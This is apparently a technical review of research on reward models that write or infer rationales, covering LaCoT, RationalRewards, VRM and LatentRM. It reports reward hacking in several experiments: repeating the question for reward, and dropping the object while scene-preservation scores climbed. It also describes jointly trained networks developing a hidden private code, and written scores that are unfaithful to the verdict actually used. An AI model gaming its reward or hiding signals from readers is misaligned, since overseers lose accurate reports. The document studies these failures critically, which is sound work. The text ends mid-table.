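PPO learned to repeat the question instead of using the calculator, because the frozen model gave repetition a high reward. Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution, which they say makes it robust to a faulty reward.

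The paper's figures suggest a different explanation. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the repeated expression had a log-reward of −2.39 and the correct working had −11.72, so a sampler that matched this reward exactly would write the repetition about 11,000 times as often. The trained sampler wrote the correct working, so it can't have been close to its target distribution. The 50 worked solutions probably led it to do this by concentrating training on good rationales, since accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95% to 23% without them.

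### LaCoT: the same idea for images

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Their rationales could run to hundreds of tokens, and the GFlowNet loss needs a reward at every possible stopping point. Their method, LaCoT, computes the reward only at every eighth token and draws a straight line between the results:

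R̃(t+i) = R(t) + (i/8)(R(t+8) − R(t)).

R is now the log of the joint probability. If R is −40 at token 16 and −36 at token 24, the estimate for token 20 is −38.

When the sampler explored freely, it began producing meaningless text. LaCoT therefore trains only on candidates whose log-probability meets a threshold, which is set using a reference rationale written by a stronger model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The threshold starts at 1.5 times the reference's log-probability, which is lenient because log-probabilities are negative, and rises to the reference's log-probability over the first 50 steps. This filter adds information beyond the label, but it measures how probable a rationale is rather than whether its reasoning is correct.

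To answer a new question, LaCoT samples several rationales, writes an answer after each and ranks the answers with a method called BiN. BiN averages the joint probability of rationale and answer over the samples, after dividing each by its length. Sun and colleagues present this as an estimate of the marginal likelihood, but as written it counts common rationales twice, because they are sampled more often and each sample also carries more weight. Ignoring length, the bullet-list remark would supply 92% of the score for A in the word-limit example, instead of the correct 75%.

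The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of visual mathematics problems and one of college-level questions (MMMU). Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest log-likelihood per token.

| Method | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.7 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.7 | 38.7 | 50.6 |
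| Supervised fine-tuning, BiN | 64.4 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 36.8 | 47.9 |
| LaCoT, best-of-N | 62.2 | 26.5 | 47.3 |
| LaCoT, BiN | 68.4 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

LaCoT with BiN did best on all three, although the paper elsewhere gives its MathVerse score as 39.7%, which would shrink its lead on that benchmark to under one point. The gain came from combining LaCoT's sampler with BiN's ranking. BiN added at most two points to the fine-tuned model, and LaCoT's sampler with best-of-N did worse than the untrained model.

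One of the rationales the paper showcases contains an error. The question is how many objects remain in a picture after removing any green rubber cubes and red matte blocks. LaCoT's rationale lists the remaining objects on six numbered lines, one of which is "Two red cylinders". The list therefore contains seven objects, but the rationale's total is six, the number of lines, which is the correct answer.

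### Does diversity protect quality?

Recent results on text make a stronger case that diversity goes with accuracy. *FlowRL* (2025) applied GFlowNet-style training to long mathematical reasoning, and *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. Both train a model to sample solutions in proportion to the original model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which is also the target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, GFlowRL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 23.0% to 40.9%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. A language model rated the diversity of GFlowRL's solutions at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for GRPO. With a 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL's accuracy lead over GRPO was only about one point.

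It is less clear that matching the distribution caused these gains. FlowRL trains an extra network to estimate the constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. When Liu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random noise, average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. They also clip large errors in GFlowRL's objective, and removing the clipping lowered accuracy by almost four points.

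Diversity helps less with rationales about preferences. A sampler that has collapsed onto the bullet-list remark never produces a rationale that counts the words. An exact posterior sampler produces one 23% of the time, so ten samples include at least one 92% of the time. A person, or a second model that can recognize a sound reason, could then pick out that rationale. Averaging over the samples can also affect the judge's confidence. But a reader who sees only one rationale will usually see the remark about bullets.

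Exact posterior sampling preserves successful alternative rationales in roughly the original model's proportions, but it can't improve the prior. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM". In another experiment, they trained a model to pick random numbers, and the GFlowNet corrected its skewed prior, but only because they had specified a uniform target. Nobody has a comparable target for rationales, so the reward relies on the original model's probabilities. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar limit for KL penalties, which preserve useful diversity if the original model is capable but can limit a weak model's improvement.

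Some later work adds information to the reward instead. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) uses a GFlowNet whose reward also depends on how well the model's internal prediction matches an image of the correct answer. A preference label doesn't provide such specific information. Changing the prior, such as by training on good critiques, would have a much larger effect. If the judge in the word-limit example started with a 70% chance of counting the words and a 20% chance of mentioning the bullets, the exact sampler would produce a word count 77% of the time with the same label.

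## RationalRewards and VRM: variational reward models

One way to change the prior is to train the judge on critiques from a stronger model. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated images, using an 8-billion-parameter judge of the same name. The judge reads a user's request and one or two images, writes a critique, and scores up to four qualities from 1 to 4: how well the image follows the request, how well an edit preserves the rest of the source image, physical and visual quality, and the accuracy of any text. The training data record only which of two images people preferred.

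### Three steps from one bound

Let x be the request together with both images, y the preference and z the critique. Wang and colleagues start from the ELBO:

E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x)).

Here p is the student, the model that becomes the judge. The guide q is a teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Their method, PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization), turns the bound into three steps:

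1. The teacher supplies samples from q. Its prompt contains the request, the images, a scoring rubric and a hint stating which image people preferred. For each quality, it writes a justification, a score for each image and a winner, and it ends with a summary.
2. A filter stands in for the first term. The teacher reads its critique again without the hint and answers which image is preferred. PARROT keeps the critique only if the answer matches the human preference. About 72% pass, which leaves 57,600 of the original 80,000 comparisons.
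3. The student learns to write the surviving critiques without the hint. Because the teacher is fixed, this ordinary supervised training also minimizes the KL term.

The pipeline follows the bound only loosely. The bound's first term measures how well the student predicts the label from a critique, but the filter tests the teacher. The KL term would penalize the teacher for critiques that the student would rarely write, but PARROT trains only the student. Like the prompt posterior sampling of Lee and colleagues, PARROT uses no importance weights, so the student learns the teacher's mix of critiques instead of the posterior.

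The 72% pass rate doesn't show how much the hint helped. Without a hint, the teacher matches human preferences on 64% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark. If the training comparisons are about as hard as those in the benchmarks, a teacher unaffected by the hints would pass at a similar rate.

Wang and colleagues report that the filter rejected critiques that mentioned things not in the images, such as a sunset, as well as critiques that favoured the wrong image despite the hint or were too vague to favour either one. But the prompt for the second reading contains the request and the critique but not the images. The filter can therefore catch an invented sunset only if the sunset makes the wrong image sound better, and a sunset invented for the preferred image would help the critique pass.

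### Scores for single images

Training an image generator requires a score for each image on its own. To create examples, Wang and colleagues give the teacher one image at a time, along with the critique that compared it with another. If that critique mentions a misspelled sign, the teacher can check for it and lower the text score. The student trains on the comparative critiques and about 98,000 single-image ones. After training, it scores a new image on each quality that applies, and the reward is the average of those scores, so an image with 3.5 for following the request and 2.5 for visual quality gets 3.0.

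The ELBO covers only the comparison, so it doesn't guarantee that the separate scores will rank two images as people did. Wang and colleagues identify two ways this step can fail. Both images may get high scores although one is clearly worse, or an image's score may depend on which other image it was compared with. They address the first problem with detailed rubrics and fractional scores, and the second by telling the teacher to judge independently and never mention the earlier critique. This instruction also affects faithfulness, because the student learns from text that reads like an inspection of a single image, although some of its content came from a comparison.

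### Accuracy against direct distillation

The table shows each judge's percentage agreement with people on two benchmarks. Direct distillation trains the same student on the same amount of teacher output, but without PARROT.

| Judge | MMRB2, text-to-image | MMRB2, editing | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
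| Teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Direct distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 80.5 |

RationalRewards beat direct distillation on every test set and did at least as well as a teacher four times its size. Newer judges have scored higher. *RubricRM* (2026), which scores images against criteria chosen for the task, reports 72.0% and 74.1% on the two text-to-image sets with a 9-billion-parameter model.

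Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from their way of producing critiques, not just from access to a larger teacher. The comparison supports this, but PARROT also adds human labels. A directly distilled student copies the teacher's verdicts, including the quarter to a third that people disagree with, while RationalRewards learns only from critiques that led the teacher to the human verdict. The paper doesn't train the same student on the labels alone, which would show what the critiques contribute, or filter critiques written without the hint, which would show what the hint contributes.

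The nearest substitute is EditReward, a 7-billion-parameter scalar model trained on 200,000 comparisons. A version of RationalRewards of the same size trained on 30,000 editing comparisons from the same source. It scored 68.5% against EditReward's 67.2% on MMRB2 editing, and 75.7% against 65.7% on GenAI-Bench editing. This suggests that the critiques help, though they also pass the teacher's knowledge to the student.

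### Training image generators

Wang and colleagues then used the judge as a reward for training image generators by reinforcement learning. The table gives three generators' overall scores on UniGenBench++, a text-to-image benchmark. MultiReward is a scalar reward.

| Reward | FLUX.1-dev | SD-3.5-Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| MultiReward | 60.1 | 62.6 | 75.6 |
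| Teacher as judge | 66.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| RationalRewards | 70.3 | 70.6 | 82.6 |

These totals may overstate the improvements. The untrained generators' overall scores are plain averages of ten category scores, but the published overall scores for the generators trained with RationalRewards are higher than their plain averages. With plain averages throughout, the gains shrink from 9.4, 9.9 and 4.2 points to 7.0, 5.1 and 2.8, though RationalRewards still comes first for all three generators.

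The critiques can also improve images without training. The judge criticizes a first image and, if any score is below 3, rewrites the request, and the generator tries once more. On a benchmark of physically realistic editing, this raised one generator's score from 41.1 to 48.1 and another's from 49.7 to 55.7. A tool that rewrites requests without seeing an image raised the scores to only 45.3 and 51.0.

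This is probably the paper's best evidence that the critiques are sound, because a critique that only predicts the preference would not help fix an image. The evidence is still indirect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten request may help just by adding detail, and they do not compare the critiques with human ones.

### Resistance to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge is harder to exploit if it must justify each score before giving it. Their evidence is mainly training curves and sample images. When they trained Qwen-Image with a scalar reward, the reward kept rising while the pictures got visibly worse. With RationalRewards, the reward on held-out requests rose together with the benchmark score.

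The benchmark's category scores show a similar pattern. MultiReward lowered the score for style by 9 to 12 points on all three generators, while RationalRewards changed it by −0.2 to +2.2 points. But the two rewards also differ in their training data and underlying models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing reasons. A better test would have the same judge score images with and without a critique. The scalar reward may also have been a weak baseline. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used image rewards each introduce their own biases and share a blind spot.

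Written reasons did not prevent reward hacking in a related experiment. In *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to place an object from one picture into a scene from another. When a judge assessed all five qualities in a single critique, the generator learned to copy the scene and leave the object out. Its score for preserving the scene rose from 4.37 to 4.86 out of 5, while its score for following the instruction fell from 3.66 to 1.42. RationalRewards might resist hacking better because, unlike that judge, it was trained on preferences, but it also assesses all its qualities in a single critique.

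### Predictive sufficiency

Wang and colleagues treat a critique as valid if it contains enough information to predict the preference, a standard they call "predictive sufficiency". This is close to the definition of an instrumental rationale.

In the word-limit example, the remark that A's bullet list is tidier meets this standard. Given the prompt and the remark, the filter would choose A, the more likely verdict with a probability of 0.90, so the remark passes. The word count also passes, and praise for B's detail fails. If the three critiques are sampled at the prior's rates, 78% of those that pass are remarks about the bullet list and 22% are word counts, compared with 75% and 23% under the exact posterior. Like TRICE's 0-or-1 rule, the filter gives no extra weight to word counts for predicting the verdict slightly better.

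Researchers who evaluate written explanations already knew about an extreme version of this problem, in which a bad rationale can score very well on predictive value by restating the label (*RORA*, 2024). The critiques behind RationalRewards are especially prone to this because their format requires a winner for each quality. *REV* (2022) describes an earlier correction that measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the label. It scores explanations that give the label away separately from those that don't, then averages the two groups. But the measure is undefined if every explanation gives the label away, and nearly all of the RationalRewards critiques do.

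The standard can also reject good reasons. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) gives the example of the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". It was meant to complement a question, so a model that sees only the rationale is missing part of the task. Similarly, a critique that points to the hand on the left of each picture might be enough for someone who can see the pictures to choose between them, but it would be no use to a filter without the images.

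Wang and colleagues argue in their defence that critiques in several parts, each tied to a definite criterion, leave less room for shortcuts. This is plausible in the word-limit example. A form with an entry for following instructions would change the prior by pushing the judge to discuss the word limit, which it could otherwise skip. But the critique would still pass the filter if that entry were wrong. A judge might write that both responses keep to the limit, give each a 4, and then prefer A for its neater bullets. The filter would recover A and keep the critique, and the student would learn to fill in the entry without counting the words.

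Miao and colleagues use a filter that does check the reasons. Their judge writes several short critiques for each quality, and a verifier compares the claims with the images. Unlike PARROT's filter, the verifier therefore uses information beyond the label. Only critiques it accepts count towards the reward. On the paper's measure of agreement with people, a single joint critique scored 0.473, separate critiques 0.629, an average of five critiques 0.659, and verified critiques 0.707. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote and verified the critiques, so the gain over averaging didn't require a stronger judge.

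A reward model can also predict preferences accurately without understanding the images well. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies HPSv3, a scalar reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Preference training raised its accuracy on one set of human preferences from 56.6% to 66.8%. But its accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9% at matching images to captions that name the same things in different arrangements, a task where guessing gives 50%. Su and colleagues blame the preference data, in which the two images being compared usually differ in both attractiveness and correctness, so a model can do well by judging attractiveness alone.

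To fix this, Su and colleagues add comparisons that pair one image with two captions, one of them wrong. Whatever makes the image attractive is then the same on both sides, so it cancels out. In the word-limit example, this would mean showing response A with two prompts, one whose limit it meets and one whose limit it exceeds. The tidy bullets would be there both times, so they couldn't explain the label. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of ordinary and single-image comparisons reached 66.3% on the preferences and kept much more of its visual understanding. Su and colleagues also found that training a model's probability of answering "Yes" preserved more visual understanding than adding a scoring layer. A judge that answers in words, such as RationalRewards, may therefore lose less, though they did not test it.

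### VRM: weights and features as latent variables

*VRM* (Variational Reward Modeling; Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies variational inference to a reward model for text, but its latent variables are numbers instead of sentences. It assumes that people first decide which objectives matter for a prompt and then judge the qualities of each response. One latent variable, w, holds the weights of the objectives. It depends only on the prompt and follows a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The other, f, holds semantic features of a response, meant to capture things like coherence and relevance. It depends on both the prompt and the response and follows a Gaussian distribution.

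A learned function r turns weights and features into a score, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(w, f_A) − r(w, f_B)).

With x now standing for the prompt alone, the bound for a comparison that A won is

E_q[log P(A preferred to B)] − KL(q(w|x) ‖ p(w)) − KL(q(f_A|x,A) ‖ p(f)) − KL(q(f_B|x,B) ‖ p(f)).

The networks that infer w and f don't take the preference as input, so they can't leak it, and they work unchanged on new prompts. VRM's KL terms pull the weights and features towards fixed priors, which limits how much information from the text can reach the score. In RationalRewards, minimizing the KL term instead makes the student imitate a teacher.

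This bound doesn't give the weights a meaning, so Liu and colleagues add a training signal from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They standardize the preferred response's four scores and convert them into target weights. If the standardized scores are 1 for honesty and 0 for the rest, the target weights are 48% for honesty and 17% for each of the others. Liu and colleagues argue that these scores implicitly contain the rater's priorities. That is doubtful, because a response can score high on honesty and still be preferred for another reason.

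### VRM's results and its bound

Liu and colleagues trained VRM and an ordinary reward model from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each judged correctly. The first four rows are categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and the last is a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback, the training dataset.

| Test set | Ordinary reward model | VRM |
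|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| Chat, hard | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Safety | 76.7 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 89.0 | 92.4 |

VRM also mostly did better as a reward for training language models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 55.3% to 65.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 44.8% to 48.1%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 55.3% to 52.0%. Longer answers may therefore account for some of the AlpacaEval 2 gain, and length is the kind of superficial cue that VRM is meant to avoid.

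The paper also proves a generalization bound. With high probability, VRM's error rate on new comparisons is at most its error rate on the training comparisons plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the total KL divergence of the inferred weights and features from their priors, and shrinks as the number of training comparisons increases if that total stays the same. Liu and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model has a penalty that training can't reduce, and therefore a looser bound.

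The total grows with the dataset, however, because it is a sum over all the training comparisons. With a large dataset, the penalty is about √(k/2), where k is the average divergence per comparison in nats, so adding more data doesn't reduce it. At 0.5 nats the penalty is 0.5, as high as the error rate of random guessing, and at 2 nats it is 1, which makes the bound useless. The penalty also leaves out the network's parameters, which are fitted to the same comparisons. The test results are much better evidence for VRM than this bound.

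### Reading the weights

A person can check VRM's priorities by looking at its weights. If truthfulness gets almost no weight on a prompt asking for medical advice, something has probably gone wrong. A developer could look for such cases across thousands of prompts. Removing the extra training signal barely changed accuracy, so VRM doesn't need weights with a human meaning to predict preferences well. Liu and colleagues describe interpretability as the signal's main benefit.

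The weights can't show why one response beat another, because they depend only on the prompt and are the same for both. The difference in scores comes from the features, which have no names. In the word-limit example, VRM might put most of its weight on instruction-following and still score A higher because one feature responds to tidy lists. A reader would see a sensible priority and a correct verdict but no sign of the bullet list's influence, which a written critique could at least mention.

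## LatentRM: reasoning trained to serve a scalar reward

A reward model can also write a critique and then turn it into a number. LatentRM, introduced by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, uses two networks to do this. A generator writes criteria, along with an evaluation and a score for each response. A scalar model reads this text and outputs its own score for each response, and only the scalar model's score is used as the reward. Training favours text that helps the scalar model predict the recorded preferences.

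### Critiques before scores

The earlier *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from other models to a scalar reward model's input, and the effect depended on which model wrote them. For a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered it to 43.1%.

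Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained a reward model to write its own critiques. Their model, CLoud, is one network with two output layers, one for text and one for a score. Its training has three steps:

1. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-405B, critiques every response in the preference data, and CLoud learns to write similar critiques.
2. CLoud writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the teacher's.
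3. CLoud learns to score each response after reading its own critique. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a weighted term that keeps it able to write critiques.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat an ordinary scalar model by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. Much of this gain depended on the second step. When the scoring layer was trained on the teacher's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model, more than its entire gain, and by 3.03 points for the larger one. The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, also supplied the preference labels, so its critiques may have been unusually informative about those labels.

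CLoud's critiques improve only by imitation. LatentRM's training also makes a critique more likely if it led to the right score.

### How LatentRM works

Both networks start as copies of the same language model, but the scalar model has the usual scoring layer in place of the layer that outputs text. The generator receives the user's request and all the candidate responses, with instructions to list criteria in order of priority, evaluate each response, and score each from 0.0 to 10.0 without ties.

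The scalar model then reads the prompt, the responses and the generator's text. Just before the i-th written score, it computes its own score, s_i = w·h_i, where h_i is its internal state and w is a learned vector. The model reads from left to right, so s₂ can depend on the first written score but s₁ can't.

Some prompts have more than two responses, so the label is a ranking. LatentRM uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings:

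p(y|x,z) = Π_{i=1}^{k} exp(s_{y_i}) / Σ_{j=i}^{k} exp(s_{y_j}),

where k is the number of responses and y_i is the one ranked in place i. Each factor is the probability of picking that response first from those not yet ranked. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.486. With two responses, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If the label contains ties, LatentRM adds up the probabilities of every strict ranking that fits.

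Like JEPO, LatentRM maximizes the lower bound that uses the prior as the guide. If θ stands for the generator's parameters and φ for the scalar model's, the objective is the average of log p_φ(y|x,z) over rationales from the generator. It has two gradients:

∇_φ L = E[∇_φ log p_φ(y|x,z)]

∇_θ L = E[log p_φ(y|x,z) ∇_θ log p_θ(z|x)].

The first is JEPO's supervised term, which now trains only the scalar model, and the second is its policy-gradient term, which trains only the generator. With two responses, the supervised term pushes their scores apart with strength 1 − p_φ(y|x,z), so the push weakens as the model assigns the label a higher probability.

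Each training step goes as follows:

1. The generator writes eight rationales for each of 128 prompts.
2. The scalar model scores the responses after reading each rationale. The log-probability of the recorded ranking is the rationale's reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight rationales from each one's reward to get its advantage. A badly formatted rationale gets an advantage 1 lower than the worst valid one.
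4. Both networks update on the same rationales.

The generator receives no separate reward or penalty for the scores it writes. Suppose a rationale in the word-limit example gives A a 6.0 and B a 7.5, but the scalar model outputs 2.1 for A and 0.4 for B. The label "A is better" then has a probability of σ(1.7), or 0.85, and the rationale's reward is −0.17, close to the maximum of zero, even though its written scores favor B.

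### Why LatentRM has no guide

Lee and colleagues considered training a guide that sees the label but decided against it. A guide would be another language model to train, and they argue that it "risks generating spurious justification solely to match any given label". Phan and colleagues did train a guide, and it copied faulty reasoning and then pasted in the correct answer, which suggests the worry is justified.

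*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found a more extreme failure in systems like the one Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built, where one network picks words for another to classify. Because the networks train together, they can settle on a private code, such as selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Giving the first network a predicted label makes such codes easier to develop. In a review that compared a beer to swamp water, a network that had been given a predicted label selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

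Withholding the label reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to the 2019 paper, a code can develop whenever the first network can predict the label accurately. LatentRM's generator receives all the responses, so it can often predict which one people preferred, and it trains alongside the only model that has to use its text. The baselines that Lee and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning have a small KL penalty for drifting from the original model. LatentRM has no such penalty, so its objective doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings. There is no evidence, however, that LatentRM has developed a code.

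### Results on Qwen3-4B

Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and three baselines from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

- The scalar baseline scores each response separately and writes nothing.
- The generative baseline writes a rationale and scores, and the written scores are its output. It trains by reinforcement learning, with Kendall's τ as the reward. This measure of agreement between two rankings is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other.
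- The multitask baseline has the same two networks as LatentRM. Its scalar model trains in the same way, but its generator trains on Kendall's τ for the written scores.

All of them used the same 43,201 prompts, covering general conversation, mathematics, science and code, safety, and comparisons designed to mislead judges. Before training, the researchers removed the 40% of examples whose labels small networks could most easily predict from shallow features of the text. This may favour sounder reasons, because if a cue such as tidiness predicts the label in most comparisons, removing the easiest ones leaves a larger share in which the cue fails.

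The table shows percent accuracy on two benchmarks not used in training. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content. In its hard comparisons, the worse response has the more attractive style. PPE Correctness uses difficult problems that require reasoning.

| Model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 77.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
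| Scalar | 75.7 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 81.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

LatentRM's accuracy falls by only 2 points from the easy to the hard comparisons, while the scalar baseline's falls by 25. The multitask baseline is just as steady, so this robustness to style doesn't depend on LatentRM's objective. It may not depend entirely on the rationale either, because the scalar baseline processes one response at a time while the other models process them all together. A scalar model that processed all the responses together without a rationale would separate the two effects.

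The best test of LatentRM's central idea is the comparison with the multitask baseline, where scores differ by only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Each result comes from a single run. On PPE Correctness, 0.2 points is about 25 of roughly 12,500 comparisons, so a different random seed could easily reverse the order.

Writing a rationale also lowered scores in one category, the part of PPE Correctness that tests following explicit instructions. LatentRM scored 55.4% and the multitask baseline 56.3%, compared with 64.1% for the scalar baseline. These instructions include constraints like the one in the word-limit example, where a good critique ought to be most useful.

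Scalar models can also reach LatentRM's level with enough data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scalar model on 26 million comparisons, which scored 81.6% on RM-Bench and 74.7% on PPE Correctness. LatentRM did about as well with roughly 600 times fewer prompts. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the same series reached 96.0% and 87.2%. *Skill-RM* (2026), a generative judge with 27 billion parameters, reached 91.5% on RM-Bench. LatentRM's strength is therefore that it needs little preference data, although the comparison isn't exact because the data also differ in quality.

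### Log-likelihoods and the loss on safety

Lee and colleagues also measured the average log-probability of the recorded rankings in a held-out part of their own data. Values closer to zero are better. The generative baseline has no entry because it writes its scores as text, which doesn't define a probability.

| Model | General | Mathematics | Science and code | Safety | Adversarial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
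| Scalar | −1.986 | −1.154 | −0.436 | −0.109 | −0.221 | −1.175 |
| Multitask | −1.917 | −0.901 | −0.379 | −0.142 | −0.153 | −1.053 |
| LatentRM | −1.899 | −0.840 | −0.373 | −0.199 | −0.149 | −1.031 |

LatentRM did best overall and in every category except safety, where it did worst. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the preferred responses in safety comparisons was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the scalar baseline. The Kendall's τ values imply that LatentRM ranked about 92.5% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the scalar baseline.

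Lee and colleagues suspect that LatentRM neglected safety because general conversation and mathematics make up 70% of the training data, but the baselines trained on the same mixture. A difference in the rewards may help explain why LatentRM trails the multitask baseline on safety, though not why both trail the scalar one. Random guessing gives a log-probability of −3.18 for a ranking of four responses but only −0.69 for a pair, so LatentRM's rewards can vary more on prompts with many responses, whereas Kendall's τ has the same range for every prompt. LatentRM doesn't rescale its rewards, so prompts with many responses, which are mostly general or mathematical, probably dominate the generator's updates.

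### Training a language model with LatentRM

The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps of GRPO. A larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, compared the resulting responses on 200 test prompts from each of the five datasets. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses.

| Opponent | Win rate of the model trained with LatentRM |
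|---|---|
| No further training | 56.9% |
| Trained with the scalar baseline | 58.5% |
| Trained with the generative baseline | 51.5% |
| Trained with the multitask baseline | 52.0% |

The model trained with LatentRM also wrote the shortest responses of the four trained models, at 1,289 tokens on average, so length doesn't explain its higher scores. Its leads over the generative and multitask baselines are too small to mean much, because the standard error with about 1,000 prompts is around 1.6 points, and that doesn't account for the uncertainty from using a single training run. On the safety and adversarial prompts, it lost to the model trained with the multitask baseline.

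### When the written and scalar scores disagree

LatentRM produces written scores and scalar scores, and the two sometimes favour different responses. For each test prompt, Lee and colleagues subtracted the score of the response labelled worst from that of the response labelled best, once using the written scores and once using the scalar scores. A negative gap means that the response labelled worst scored higher.

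When LatentRM's written scores were wrong in this way, its scalar model often still favoured the right response. The multitask baseline recovered from such errors much less often. Lee and colleagues conclude that LatentRM uses the reasoning as evidence rather than just repeating the written scores. They suggest that training can focus the generator on informative evaluations because it doesn't require the written scores to be correct.

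This is plausible, since *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that several recent models, used as judges, sometimes record good evidence and then decide against it. In the word-limit example, the generator might correctly write that B exceeds the limit, but then praise B's detail at length and give B the higher written score. The scalar model could still favour A if it had learned from thousands of labels that broken limits usually matter more than extra detail. Its verdict would then depend on a sound reason in the text, even though the generator had given that reason too little weight.

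But the scalar model could also recover from a bad evaluation by ignoring it, because it reads the responses as well as the rationale. The scalar baseline reached a Kendall's τ of 0.673 without a rationale, compared with 0.712 for LatentRM, which suggests that much of the ranking can be learned from the responses alone.

Chance could also produce some recoveries if the generator samples its scores. Suppose it would give A an 8.0 with probability 0.7 and a 7.0 with probability 0.3, and always gives B a 7.5. A has the higher average, but the written scores put B first 30% of the time. The scalar model works from the state just before the score, which may reflect the whole range of possible scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) avoids this noise in ordinary judges by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Doing the same with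 LatentRM's written scores would show how many of the disagreements remain.

Even judges not trained this way can contain better information than their verdicts show. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark in which the response that looks better is actually worse. The verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while small classifiers trained on the judges' internal states agreed 84.6% of the time. The classifiers still agreed 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The researchers caution that a preference can be extracted from a judge's internal state even if the judge didn't use it. LatentRM's recoveries likewise show that the right order can be extracted from the responses and the rationale together, but not which of the two it came from.

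The test against the multitask baseline has another problem. The baseline's generator is trained to write correct scores, so its remaining errors are probably on hard comparisons, where its scalar model is also likely to fail. LatentRM's generator isn't trained to do this and may also write wrong scores for easy comparisons, which its scalar model can correct without much help from the text. A fairer test would compare recovery on the same prompts.

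Whatever explains the recoveries, the written scores no longer give the verdict that LatentRM uses. A developer might read that B deserves 7.5 and A only 6.0 while the reward trains a language model to write more responses like A. In such a case the written scores are unfaithful, though the written evaluations might still be faithful. Showing the scalar scores next to the text would reveal the conflict but not explain it.

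### Experiments that would separate the explanations

In the word-limit example, an experimenter could keep the prompt and responses fixed and change the rationale in three ways: reverse the statement that B exceeds the limit, change only the numbers in the written scores, or have another model paraphrase the evaluations. The explanations predict different results:

| What the scalar model mainly uses | Reverse the fact | Change the written scores | Paraphrase |
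|---|---|---|---|
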